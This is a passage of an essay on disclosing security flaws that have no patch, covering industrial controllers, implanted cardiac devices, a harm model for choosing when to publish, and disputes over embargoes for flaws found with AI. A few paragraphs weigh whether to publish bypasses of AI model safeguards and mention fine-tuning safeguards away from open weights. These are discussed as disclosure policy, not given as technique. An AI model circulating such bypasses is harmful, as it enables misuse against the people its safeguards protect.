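Wightman (2012) also argued that it was better to release the tools early and force a change than to leave the same controllers in place until attackers caught up. Governments and other capable attackers had almost certainly found these flaws already, Wightman reasoned, while less skilled attackers didn't yet know enough about industrial plants to do much damage with the tools, but might in five or ten years. Wightman expected someone to misuse the tools soon and admitted to losing sleep over it.

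At the conference, Kevin Hemsley of ICS-CERT questioned the decision to publish the flaws before notifying the manufacturers. Hemsley was also concerned that many of the flaws were in the hardware or basic design and would be much harder to fix than software mistakes. Peterson replied that the manufacturers already knew about a large share of the problems and had chosen not to fix them.

Eric Byres, whose company sold security equipment for control systems, doubted that the tactic would work. In Tofino Security's *S4 SCADA Security Symposium Takeaway*, he cited Sean McBride's analysis of 364 publicly known flaws in industrial products, fewer than half of which had patches. One manufacturer, Advantech, had patched only one of its 12 public flaws, though half of them had exploits. Byres thought manufacturers felt little pressure because the security community and attackers heard about such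 flaws but most customers didn't.

McBride's figures give good reason to doubt that publishing an exploit reliably produces a patch. They don't show that waiting would have worked better, and a patch for the D20 was unlikely because GE had already refused to fix it.

Advance notice could still have given other people time to prepare defences. The day after the talk, ICS-CERT published an alert, *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors*, while it was still trying to confirm the flaws and identify useful mitigations. It could offer plant operators only general advice to keep controllers off the internet, put them behind firewalls and use secure methods for remote access. The new tools had already made attacks easier for people with less skill. With 45 days' notice, ICS-CERT might have had specific instructions ready for each controller.

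Peterson's and Wightman's arguments also make a stronger case for warning owners than for giving attackers tools. An owner could use Tenable's checks to find out which controllers were at risk without retrieving their passwords. Attackers could use a scanner too, but they would still have had more work to do. Peterson would presumably answer that ten years of warnings had achieved little and that executives needed to see an attack succeed.

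Basecamp may have changed how the government handled reports. Wightman suspected that manufacturers had pressured ICS-CERT into no longer counting weaknesses built into a product's design as vulnerabilities, and noted that its announcements about Basecamp did call them vulnerabilities. In July 2012, ICS-CERT announced that it might publish after 45 days if a manufacturer was unresponsive or wouldn't set a reasonable schedule. Dale Peterson, who had criticised ICS-CERT for letting manufacturers choose the date, welcomed the change in *SCADA Vulnerabilities* (2012). The timing suggests that Basecamp had some influence but doesn't prove it.

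The benefits to plant operators were slower and less certain. Krebs on Security (2012) reported in October that some manufacturers would fix the flaws only in future generations of hardware. The same article described a list of more than half a million devices related to control systems that researchers could reach over the internet. The list wasn't limited to the models Basecamp tested, but it shows that the advice to keep such equipment offline was often not followed. The plants and the people who depended on them carried most of the risk, though Basecamp's researchers chose the disclosure date.

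### The 2008 pacemaker study

Four years earlier, computer scientists and a cardiologist had disclosed a flaw in an implanted device without giving attackers a tool. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Daniel Halperin, Thomas Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues studied a Medtronic defibrillator, which monitors a patient's heart and delivers a shock if the rhythm becomes dangerous. Doctors adjust it by radio with a machine called a programmer.

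The researchers recorded these radio signals and sent their own with inexpensive equipment. From a few centimetres away, they could read private patient information, switch off treatments and make the device deliver a shock that could cause a dangerous heart rhythm. They tested the device on a lab bench, not in a patient.

"Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators: Software Radio Attacks and Zero-Power Defenses" (2008) described what an attacker could do but deliberately left out details that would have helped someone repeat the attacks. The researchers also built prototype defences that drew no power from the implant's battery, including one that made a sound to alert the patient when someone tried to communicate with the device. Manufacturers could consider these defences for future products, but nobody could add them to the defibrillators that patients already had.

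If the researchers had delayed the whole paper until those devices were safe, they might have had to wait until surgeons had replaced them. Publishing without the details let manufacturers, regulators and other researchers start work on the problem immediately, while an attacker would still have had to repeat much of the research. The researchers also told the public that the risk was low and that patients should not refuse a device their doctor recommended.

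This approach had drawbacks. Independent researchers had less information for checking the results, and patients learned of a danger they could do almost nothing about. But the attack required skill, equipment and close physical access, so few people could exploit the flaw, and withholding the details probably reduced that number further. Withholding one bypass for an AI model may achieve less, because the bypass may be a short piece of text that anyone can copy, and finding another can be as easy as trying different wordings.

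### Medtronic's programmers

In January 2017, the security researchers Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts reported flaws in how Medtronic's CareLink 2090 pacemaker programmers received software updates. The programmers did not adequately check that an update came from Medtronic, so an attacker who could tamper with the update might take control of a programmer and use it to change the settings of a patient's pacemaker.

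Medtronic took about ten months to assess the report. In February 2018 it told customers that the remaining risk was acceptable, and ICS-CERT published an advisory that offered hospitals precautions instead of a software update. Rios and Butts disagreed. They demonstrated an attack at the Black Hat security conference in August 2018, roughly 18 months after their first report, and said that the problems remained.

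In October 2018, Medtronic switched off internet updates for the roughly 34,000 programmers and arranged for its staff to install updates by hand. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, announced the change and said it knew of no patients harmed by attackers exploiting the flaws.

About 21 months after the first report, Medtronic closed off the attack with a compensating control. It turned off a connection and sent people to deliver updates, without having to alter anyone's implant or finish a new version of the programmer's software. This would have caused some inconvenience in 2017 too, but there is no obvious technical reason it had to wait until late 2018.

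A 90-day deadline would have expired in spring 2017. An advisory then could have told hospitals to disconnect the device programmers from the network without explaining how to forge an update. Instead, hospitals went more than a year without a public warning, and patients had no way of knowing about the weaknesses in equipment they relied on. Rios and Butts spent months arguing with the company and preparing demonstrations. Their separate work on Medtronic's insulin pumps preceded a recall in 2019.

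Medtronic could point out that it knew of no attacks and that an attacker would have needed access to the network connection. These are good reasons to rate a flaw as less urgent, but not to keep it from customers.

### The St. Jude dispute

On August 25, 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters announced that pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical had serious security flaws. It had also bet that St. Jude's share price would fall. The security company MedSec had found the flaws and had not told St. Jude about them, and it stood to profit from the same bet. St. Jude's shares fell about 5% that day.

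The flaws involved Merlin@home, a home transmitter that reads a patient's implant by radio and sends the data to the patient's doctor. Muddy Waters claimed that attackers could misuse the transmitter's connection to make an implant malfunction or drain its battery, but it did not publish the details needed to carry out the attacks. MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, argued that St. Jude had neglected security for years and would have suppressed a private report.

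St. Jude called the allegations false and misleading, and in September it sued both firms. Researchers at the University of Michigan questioned part of the evidence, because the error messages that supposedly showed a crashed implant could appear when a device wasn't connected to a heart. In October, the security consultancy Bishop Fox, working for Muddy Waters's side in the lawsuit, reported that it had reproduced attacks on the implants.

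In the meantime, patients had to choose between conflicting instructions. Muddy Waters had published a cardiologist's advice to unplug the transmitters, while the FDA told patients to keep using their devices as instructed. Unplugging the transmitter removed one route for an attack but also stopped the remote monitoring that can warn a doctor about a failing battery or an abnormal heart rhythm, and few patients could have judged which danger was greater.

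On January 9, 2017, the FDA confirmed that an attacker could exploit vulnerabilities in the transmitter to send an implant commands that might drain its battery or cause inappropriate pacing or shocks. The agency knew of no patients harmed this way. St. Jude, which Abbott had bought days earlier, began sending a patch to the transmitters automatically, and the FDA told patients to keep them plugged in to receive it. A firmware update for the implanted pacemakers followed in August 2017.

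St. Jude's patch came about four and a half months after the announcement, much sooner than Medtronic's response to Rios and Butts. Publicity may have made St. Jude and the FDA act faster. But the companies had different problems, and St. Jude could already update its transmitters remotely, so the comparison doesn't show that skipping the embargo saved time.

Because there was no embargo, nobody independent had checked the claims before patients heard them. MedSec and Muddy Waters had a financial reason to make the flaws sound serious, and St. Jude had one to play them down. If MedSec had gone to ICS-CERT or the FDA first, specialists could have tested the devices and doctors could have agreed on advice about the transmitters. MedSec could still have insisted on a deadline. Skipping this step also hurt shareholders who sold at a loss, but patients had more at stake because the devices were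 implanted in their chests.

### Using the time for compensating controls

The St. Jude dispute suggests that an embargo can be useful even without a patch, because it gives people time to check whether the report is correct. They can also work out which products and versions the flaw affects and whether the proposed defence is safe. This is especially important for medical devices, because bad advice can injure someone even without an attack.

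The other use of an embargo is to prepare defences outside the product. The security consultancy IOActive (2012) argued that vendors are not the only ones who can protect their customers. It suggested that makers of industrial equipment work with companies that sell intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for signs of an attack. The detection companies could learn to recognise attempts to exploit the flaw while it was still secret, giving customers some protection before the manufacturer fixed it.

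Existing disclosure policies allow defenders to prepare before publication, including with measures other than a patch. CERT/CC may share a report before publication with trusted experts and with critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk. CISA's process includes time, when possible, for users to obtain, test and apply mitigations before the public learns of the flaw. Under the 2026 guide, configuration changes and additional security controls are appropriate remediation, and vendors should release guidance on them on schedule, even outside their normal release cycle.

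Warning some operators privately before publication may be unfair, because they can protect themselves while others remain exposed without knowing it. It also increases the number of people who could leak the vulnerability. Private warnings therefore make sense only for those who can do something useful before publication, such as a company that can write a filter for thousands of customers.

When only compensating controls are possible, the embargo should last until someone has confirmed the flaw and the main defences are ready to use, with a fixed deadline in case that work stalls. The 45- and 90-day limits in existing policies are reasonable, though they are based on convention rather than calculation. Disconnecting a machine from a network may take only a few days to organise, and waiting the full 90 days would then leave people exposed for longer than necessary. If attackers are already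 exploiting the flaw, the advice should go out even if it is unfinished.

Waiting to disclose until every holder has applied the defence would not work, because most of them can't apply it until they hear about it. The 2026 guide also warns vendors not to assume that customers have already applied recommended protections. A vendor makes this mistake if it keeps a flaw secret because its manual tells customers to use a firewall.

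As in the React case, the finder can still withhold details when the embargo ends. In mitigation-first publication, the finder reveals that the flaw exists and how to defend against it, but withholds what an attacker needs. Dragos, for example, publishes a flaw's impact and the defences against it but never its exploit code. Vendors have accepted part of this principle. In 2012, a working group of industrial manufacturers recommended that companies disclose exceptionally dangerous flaws they find in their own products "even in situations where a resolution is not available".

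An embargo on a flaw in published weights would help holders who want protection, because it would give hosting companies, model hubs and deployers time to prepare their defences. Keeping a bypass secret from a holder who wants to misuse the model helps only until they find it or another one, and helps little if they can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

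## A worked model of when to publish

A 45- or 90-day deadline doesn't account for how soon, if ever, someone else might find the flaw, or for how many people a warning would protect. Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring at CERT/CC developed a more general way to compare disclosures, based on the order in which events happen.

### Six events in 70 possible orders

In the model that Householder and Spring (2022) set out in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, six events matter in the life of a flaw:

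- The vendor learns of the flaw (V).
- The vendor has a fix ready (F).
- Holders or the vendor install the fix (D, for "deployed").
- The public learns that the flaw exists (P).
- Someone publishes an exploit (X).
- Someone observes attacks (A).

CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* applies three rules that reduce the 720 possible orders of six events to 70. A vendor has to know about a flaw before it can have a fix ready, and the fix has to be ready before anyone can install it. If the public learns of the flaw before the vendor does, the vendor learns of it next. A published exploit reveals the flaw, so the public learns of the flaw either before the exploit is published or immediately afterward.

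CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* gives 12 preferences for comparing these orders, each of which is that one event should come before another. Nine are that V, F and D should each come before P, X and A. The others are that the public should learn of the flaw before an exploit appears and before attacks begin, and that an exploit should appear before attacks do. This last preference reflects CERT/CC's judgement that attackers have a bigger advantage when the attacks come first, not an opinion on whether people should publish exploits. The best order, V-F-D-P-X-A, satisfies all 12 preferences, and the worst, A-X-P-V-F-D, satisfies none. If the first probes for vulnerable servers count as attacks, the order for React's flaw was V-F-P-A-X-D, which satisfies eight.

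Events can also happen in a good order by luck. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* calculates how often each preferred order would occur if every possible next event were equally likely. The vendor would learn of the flaw before any attacks 75% of the time, but the fix would be in place before the public knew only 3.7% of the time. Householder (2022) points out in *Designing Vultron* that a vendor can put a fix in place before the public knows only if it can update its products without the owners doing anything.

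### The same model without a fix

If no fix is coming, F and D no longer apply, and neither do the six preferences that mention them. The remaining four events can occur in 12 orders, down from 70, and only V-P-X-A satisfies all six remaining preferences. The finder controls V and P, and can make an early X less likely by withholding the exploit, as in mitigation-first publication.

However, the model may drop too many preferences here. Householder writes that deployers "can take no action until a fix is ready", but they can act when compensating controls exist, such as disconnecting Medtronic's programmers from the network. If F means that some defence is ready and D means that holders have applied it, all 12 preferences apply again. Some holders can even reach D before P, since a hosting company can start filtering requests before the announcement.

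But the model treats deployment as a single event, when a compensating control often protects only some of the holders. It also records only the order of events, as CERT/CC acknowledges, so it doesn't distinguish attacks that begin a day after publication from attacks that begin three years later. Deciding when to publish requires some estimate of the time and the number of people involved.

### Calculating the harm

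This example uses invented numbers and is not part of Householder and Spring's work. Suppose a flaw causes 1 unit of harm a month once it is public and nobody has a defence. While the flaw is secret, it causes harm only if someone else finds it. If others find such flaws at a steady monthly rate λ, the chance that someone has found this one within t months is 1−e^(−λt), which is also the expected harm per month at that point.

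A defence will be ready in month M. Its reach, c, is the share of vulnerable copies or devices that actually get it. The comparison ends in month L, when holders have perhaps replaced the product. The total harm is then:

- **Publishing in month M:** ∫₀ᴹ(1−e^(−λt))dt + (1−c)(L−M)
- **Staying silent:** ∫₀ᴸ(1−e^(−λt))dt

The integrals add up the expected harm during the secret period, and (1−c)(L−M) is the harm to everyone the defence misses after publication.

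In one example, a defence is ready after 3 months, the horizon is 36 months and the rediscovery rate is 0.05. The three months of secrecy cause 0.2 units of harm. If the defence then reaches 80% of holders, the other 20% are exposed for 33 months, which adds 6.6 units, for a total of 6.8. Silence causes 19.3 units, so publishing is much better. If the defence reaches 20% of holders, publishing causes 26.6 units and silence is better. The table gives the results for this rate and three others, including the reach at which publishing and silence cause equal harm.

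| Rediscovery rate λ | Chance of rediscovery within a year | Cost of silence | Cost of publishing, 80% reach | Cost of publishing, 20% reach | Break-even reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 6% | 3.1 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 91% |
| 0.02 | 21% | 10.3 | 6.7 | 26.5 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 19.3 | 6.8 | 26.6 | 42% |
| 1 | Almost 100% | 35.0 | 8.6 | 28.4 | 0.15% |

Faster rediscovery greatly increases the harm from staying silent but barely changes the harm from publishing. When λ is 1, others will probably find the flaw within weeks, and almost any defence is worth announcing.

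Waiting for the defence is still better than publishing immediately, which would leave everyone exposed for the first three months. Whatever the reach, waiting saves (1−e^(−λM))/λ units, which is 2.8 when λ is 0.05 but only 0.95, about a third as much, when λ is 1.

Waiting can make sense even after the defence is ready, because secrecy also protects the people the defence will miss. Expected harm is lowest if the finder publishes when the chance that someone else has found the flaw equals the share of holders the defence will miss. With λ at 0.05 and a reach of 80%, this happens at about four and a half months, but waiting until then rather than publishing at month 3 reduces expected harm by only 0.04 units. When λ is 1, the best date has already passed by month 3 for both levels of reach in the table, so the finder should publish as soon as the defence is ready.

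These results assume that one secret finder causes as much harm as all the attackers who would read a public notice. That is harsh on silence, because some finders are honest and will simply report the flaw. If secret finders do a tenth as much damage, the harm from silence is only 3.5 units even when λ is 1, and the break-even reach rises from 0.15% to 90%. The calculation is also harsh on publishing, because it assumes that attackers learn everything they need from the notice. If the finder withholds the details and this halves the harm to unprotected holders, the harm from publishing is 13.4 units when λ is 0.05 and the reach is 20%, which is less than the harm from silence.

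### How often people found the same flaws before AI

Two studies from 2017 measured rediscovery. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the OpenSSL encryption library. At least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

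*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, reported much lower figures. RAND obtained data on 207 exploits, and the flaws they used, from a private research group that served as a stand-in for a government's hackers. Other people found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws the group was holding in a typical 90-day period, and 5.7% in a typical year. The flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years.

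RAND's yearly figure corresponds to a λ of about 0.005 and the Android figure to about 0.02, the top two rows of the table. For publishing to do better than staying silent, a defence would have to reach 91% of holders at the RAND rate and 69% at the Android rate. The older evidence therefore somewhat supports keeping quiet about a flaw that few holders can defend against.

Part of the gap between the studies comes from the kinds of flaws they covered. RAND's group chose flaws that would be useful in operations, while Herr and colleagues counted any serious flaw reported to the vendor. Neither study could count the people who matter most in the calculation, those who found a flaw and kept it to themselves. Even public rediscoveries can go unrecorded. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. Rediscoveries can also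 be overcounted, because, as Herr and colleagues note, some people report the same flaw under several names to collect extra rewards.

The rate also falls over time. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Herr and colleagues' figures for Android imply that others found about 14% of the flaws in the first month, roughly 4% of the remainder in each of the next two, and less than 1% a month from the fourth month to the sixth. People rarely report a flaw again after a patch is out, which may account for some of the drop. But some flaws are probably much easier to find than others. If so, the risk of rediscovery is concentrated in the first weeks of an embargo, and a flaw that has stayed secret for six months may stay secret for much longer.

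### The 2026 argument over flaws found with AI

In April 2026, Stanley asked on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found with AI. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaw. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, arguing that a language model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question.

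Several maintainers had evidence for this. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the Linux company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using AI were sending in the same flaws during the embargo. Bagnall (2026) estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had duplicate reports. Bagnall didn't give a period, but if the duplicates arrived within three months, λ would be about 0.14. The break-even reach in the illustration would then be about 15%, far lower than at the 2017 rates.

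Some projects changed their rules. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. Reporters must still keep the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, out of public messages. ISC maintains BIND, which translates website names into internet addresses. According to its *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026), ISC now releases tests that trigger the bugs along with its announcements, since AI can mostly find the flaws anyway. It still develops the fixes in private.

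Embargoes also take work, and Bachmeyer (2026) argued that secrecy can delay the patch. Stanley wanted to make reports public so that more people could help. In the illustration with λ at 1 and a reach of 80%, publishing immediately would be better than waiting if outside help got the defence ready in less than about 1.8 months instead of three. With λ at 0.05, no amount of help would make up for losing the secret period.

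Stanley worried that AI companies train their models on users' conversations, which could expose secret flaws to other users. Stanley's colleagues defended embargoes, replying that new data takes about six months to reach a model, longer than the projects' 90-day limit, and that some business contracts forbid such training. They also said that searching with AI is slow and expensive, so someone else might not find the flaw. Bagnall added that AI makes it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit, which is a reason to coordinate fixes. Stanley continued to use embargoes but advised colleagues to avoid unnecessary ones.

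Experiments also suggest that rediscovery with AI is common but far from certain. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran identical scans five times and compared the results with flaws identified by the security company Snyk's own scanner. Of the 158 known flaws that the models found at all, 134 appeared in all five scans. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on flaws that other AI models had originally discovered in real software. When given the right files, the models could find most of these flaws again, though no single run found most of them. With extra context, 21 of the flaws were found by every model and 11 by none. Most of the easy ones were in JavaScript or PHP and most of the hard ones were in C, so using a single λ for all flaws found with AI would be misleading.

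Models can miss harder flaws even when told where to look. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 found two of six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these results probably understate what an attacker could find now.

People who find a flaw also don't always use it. CyberScoop (2026) reported that the security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that were found with AI and disclosed in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws disclosed in that period. These figures don't include secret attacks, but they are a reason to doubt that every rediscovery causes a full unit of harm. The maintainers' evidence is much stronger on how quickly others find a flaw than on how much damage they do before it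 becomes public.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that a silent finder tells nobody who could help, but the finder can privately warn a few large hosting companies. If λ is 0.05 and those companies can protect half of all copies from month 3, the harm from public silence falls from 19.3 units to 9.8. A public announcement then has to reach 71% of holders, instead of 42%, to result in less harm. This favours private warnings when a few companies serve most users, provided that the warnings don't leak.

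The calculation also treats the number of vulnerable copies as fixed, but a public warning can change it, because a hospital that knows about a flaw can buy a different device and a company can choose a different AI model. Publicity may also push the developer to make a safer successor, as Peterson hoped after Firesheep, though Byres's doubts about Project Basecamp are a reason not to count on it. Both effects favour publishing, and they could matter more than anything in the table for a product that will be on sale for years.

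Finally, the calculation assumes that everyone the defence reaches wants it, which isn't true of people who hold an AI model's weights in order to misuse it. The harm done by those who can already fine-tune away the safeguards shouldn't count for or against publishing a bypass. But publishing a prompt that less skilled holders can copy adds harm, however many people the defence reaches.

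## Industrial control systems: publishing defences before patches

In the calculation above, announcing an unpatched flaw reduces harm only if a defence reaches enough holders. Companies and cities that run factories, power grids and waterworks regularly receive such announcements. CISA published 508 advisories about industrial systems in 2025, some of which concern flaws the manufacturer does not plan to patch.

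### Why controllers stay unpatched

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, reads sensors and operates motors, pumps and valves according to a program. Engineers write the program on a PC, called an engineering workstation, and send it to the controller over the plant's network. The controller may then run it many times a second for 20 years or more.

Updating a controller's firmware, its built-in software, usually means stopping the process it runs. Some plants schedule a stop once a year or less, and a failed update can make it last longer than planned. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI and six other US agencies, recommends installing patches during scheduled downtime, but adds that flaws attackers are known to exploit may need patching sooner.

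Some controllers perform safety functions, such as stopping a press when a worker opens its guard. Specialists test and certify these controllers together with their firmware, so a firmware update may require repeating the tests and sometimes the certification. Manufacturers also stop supporting older models, often long before the hardware wears out.

Other weaknesses come from the original design. Engineers designed many industrial protocols, the rules by which machines exchange messages, for closed networks where they trusted every device. Modbus, which dates from 1979 and is still common, has no way to check who sent a command. A manufacturer can't fix this by patching a controller alone, because every machine that talks to it would have to change too.

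### An advisory for a flaw with no patch

Rockwell Automation's Logix controllers have a flaw of this kind, CVE-2021-22681. The controllers are supposed to accept engineering commands only from Rockwell's software, which signs its messages with a secret key. According to Claroty's *Critical Authentication Bypass in Rockwell Software*, an attacker could discover the key through the software and use it on any Logix controller. The controller would treat the attacker's computer as a genuine workstation and let it change the program that runs the machinery.

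Claroty reported the flaw to Rockwell in 2019. Researchers at Soonchunhyang University in South Korea and at the security company Kaspersky found it independently. Rockwell and CISA disclosed it publicly on February 25, 2021, still without a patch. The embargo had lasted more than a year, compared with the usual 45 or 90 days.

**Affected products.** CISA's *Rockwell Automation Logix Controllers (Update A)* (2021) lists 17 controller models and three software products. It gives the affected versions of the main engineering program, Studio 5000 Logix Designer, as "Versions 21 and later", so upgrading doesn't help. Normally, readers can use this part of an advisory to work out which version is safe. Rockwell Automation's *CVE-2021-22681* (2021), last revised in March 2026, also lists a newer controller, the ControlLogix 5590.

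CISA gave the flaw a CVSS severity score of 10.0, the highest possible. CVSS combines eight judgements. Here, the attack works over a network, is simple, and requires neither an account nor any action by a user. It can seriously damage confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* gives a score of 9.8, which is what the formula produces if the damage does not spread. Both scores count as critical. Neither score depends on how the plant is set up, so a controller on the open internet scores the same as one behind several firewalls.

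CISA and Rockwell explained what the key does and what an attacker could do with it, but not how to extract it. Claroty also withheld the extraction method, and SecurityWeek called its account a "high-level description". This was mitigation-first publication, but readers of the advisory still learned that there was a key to look for, and CISA warned that exploiting the flaw took little skill.

Rockwell determined that a patch could not mitigate the flaw, probably because the next version of the software would have to contain a new key, which someone could find again. Every installed controller would also need an update to reject the old key.

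The longest part of the advisory covers compensating controls, the steps operators can take in place of a patch. Some apply to every controller model, such as keeping controllers off the internet and behind firewalls. The rest depend on the hardware, as the table shows.

| Controller | Lock the program with the mode switch | Add CIP Security |
|---|---|---|
| ControlLogix 5590, and 5580 with version 32 or later | Yes | Through the controller's front port or an added network module |
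| ControlLogix 5580 with version 31 | Yes | After updating to version 32, or with an added module |
| ControlLogix 5570 with version 31 or later | Yes | With an added module |
| CompactLogix 5370 and 5380 | Yes | With a separate proxy device |
| Other hardware models, including the GuardLogix safety controllers | Yes | Not offered |
| SoftLogix 5800 | No | Not offered |

The mode switch is a physical switch on the controller. In the "Run" position, it prevents anyone from changing the program over the network, even someone with the key. It costs nothing to use, but an engineer has to go to the controller before each legitimate change, which may mean a long drive if the controller is at a remote pumping station. The FBI and its partners warn operators to check the program before setting the switch to "Run", since this locks in whatever program is there, including an attacker's version.

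CIP Security makes the controller and the workstation prove their identities with certificates or keys that the operator manages, so an attacker who has Rockwell's built-in key still can't connect. Rockwell Automation wrote in 2026 that CIP Security "remediates" the flaw when an operator deploys it properly, but the company still marks the flaw as uncorrected. The old check is as weak as before, and the operator has put a stronger one in front of it. Several models need extra hardware for this, a proxy that became available only in May 2021, more than two months after the announcement.

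Finally, Rockwell tells operators how to detect an attack that gets through, mainly by watching the controller's change log and using software to compare the controller's program with an earlier copy. This doesn't prevent the first change, but it can shorten the time that a pump or furnace runs on an attacker's instructions.

### Attackers use the flaw

In March 2021, CISA knew of no public exploit targeting the flaw. On March 5, 2026, it added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. According to SecurityWeek's *Rockwell Vulnerability Allowing Remote ICS Hacking Exploited in Attacks*, US federal agencies had until March 26 to address it. Since there was no patch, they had to apply the mitigations or stop using the product. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2021-22681*, now lists exploitation as active and the attack as automatable. Rockwell's advisory still listed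 no patch in September 2026.

SecurityWeek noted that Rockwell had released no information about the attacks. Tenable attributes them to hackers affiliated with Iran. The FBI and its partners say such hackers have been attacking American controllers, including Rockwell's, since at least March 2026, but the July update of their advisory does not mention CVE-2021-22681. According to the update, the attackers rented servers, installed the manufacturers' own programming software on them and connected to badly configured controllers over the internet. Someone using genuine Rockwell software does not need to extract its key, so these attackers may not have needed the flaw.

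The agencies did see a connection in the defences. The April version of their advisory, which Red Sky Alliance's *CISA Alert Code* reproduces, referred operators to Rockwell's advisory on the flaw. The mode switch and the firewall block both an attacker with a copy of Rockwell's software and one with a stolen key. A patch that repaired just the key check would have stopped only the attacker with the stolen key.

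The attackers copied programs from the controllers, changed them and sent them back. At one American site, the altered program kept the original functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. Other changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become dangerous without the operators knowing. Some victims had interruptions and lost money.

### How isolation works, and how it fails

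An attacker can't use Rockwell's flaw without a way to send messages to the controller, so network isolation removes as many routes to it as possible. The operator puts the controllers on their own network, with a firewall between them and the office computers. The firewall blocks outside traffic to port 44818, the numbered channel on which Rockwell controllers receive engineering commands. An engineer working from elsewhere connects first to a gateway, which checks the engineer's identity and passes on only permitted connections.

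The gateway can also supply protections that the controller lacks. The FBI and its partners note that it can require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It can also block repeated password guesses. The controller is still flawed, but an attacker now has to defeat a newer machine that the operator can patch without stopping the plant.

A published defence doesn't help if the operator never applies it. In March 2026, five years after Rockwell's advisory and two years after the company again urged customers to disconnect their equipment from the internet, SecurityWeek used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to find nearly 6,000 Rockwell devices still online. Some may not have had the flaw, and some owners may have locked the program with the mode switch, so the count doesn't measure how many operators applied a defence. It does show that thousands of devices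 lacked the most basic protection, which is being disconnected from the internet.

Operators can also wrongly believe that a controller is isolated. Remote sites often use cellular modems, which create a route around the main firewall. The agencies describe one case in which attackers installed a remote-access program on victims' modems. An advisory that reaches only the plant's owner may not reach the person who installed the modem. Maintenance companies may need an internet connection to monitor equipment, and may not know that attackers are looking for such connections, so the agencies advise operators to speak to these companies directly.

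Isolation also does little once an attacker is inside the network. Many operators use a virtual private network (VPN), which gives a remote computer an encrypted connection to the plant. According to CISA, a VPN is "only as secure as the connected devices", so malware on an engineer's laptop can enter the plant's network through the VPN. If the laptop has access to the controllers, the malware may be able to exploit a flaw in them that has been public for years.

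Disconnecting a controller after an attack doesn't repair a program the attacker has changed. In late 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised at least 75 devices made by Unitronics, an Israeli manufacturer, and replaced their programs. The FBI and its partners wrote in 2026 that the malicious code was still appearing. They advise operators to compare each running program with a known good copy, and to check that any backup is clean before restoring it.

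A defensive measure such as a firewall rule may block a message that the process depends on, so CISA reminds operators to assess the impact before they change anything. Adding such a measure is usually easier than replacing firmware, and the operator can reverse it. But it requires someone who knows which machines need to communicate, and a small water utility may not employ such a person.

### Vendors that do not fix, or cannot deliver the fix

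Rockwell could at least offer several specific defences. Festo, a German maker of automation equipment, chose not to fix two controllers that did not require authentication for an important web page. CISA's *Festo CPX-CEC-C1 and CPX-CMXX*, published on September 30, 2025, says that "no fix is planned" and advises owners to restrict access to the web server and replace the controllers with successor models.

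Festo's decision leaves its customers to pay for new hardware or keep defending the old. Announcing it is still more useful to them than silence or a vague promise. An operator who knows that no patch is coming can budget for a replacement and has no reason to put off installing a firewall.

Mitsubishi Electric's customers had less clarity. Ivan Speziale of the security company Nozomi Networks found several flaws in the MELSEC iQ-R series, including in controllers that perform safety functions. AusCERT's *ESB-2021.3013* records that in 2021 Mitsubishi planned to release corrected firmware for two of them. Mitsubishi released it, but CISA's *Mitsubishi Electric MELSEC iQ-R Series (Update B)* explains that owners can't update existing products to the fixed version. The same was true of another flaw Speziale found, in which, according to Mitsubishi Electric, the controller sends login details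 other than the password without encryption, and an attacker who intercepts them can log in.

The fix therefore protects only people who buy a new unit. Owners of old units still have to rely on firewalls, limits on remote access and lists of permitted network addresses. Some may have waited for the promised firmware before taking these steps. A vendor that announces a future patch should say, as soon as it knows, whether installed products can use it.

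In April 2024, Dark Reading's *ICS Network Controllers Open to Remote Exploit, No Patches Available* (2024) reported that Unitronics had not responded to CISA about a flaw in how its Vision controllers stored passwords. CISA published anyway, with only general advice. Attackers had compromised Unitronics devices only months earlier, so waiting for a reply would have been hard to justify. But without the manufacturer's help, CISA could not offer the model-by-model instructions that Rockwell's customers received.

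Dragos found that about a quarter of advisories offered neither a patch nor a mitigation, and that about a quarter of severity scores were wrong. Dragos sells security, so it benefits if customers think public advisories are inadequate. The first figure also understates how many flaws have no patch, because it excludes advisories like Rockwell's, which offered plenty of mitigations but no patch.

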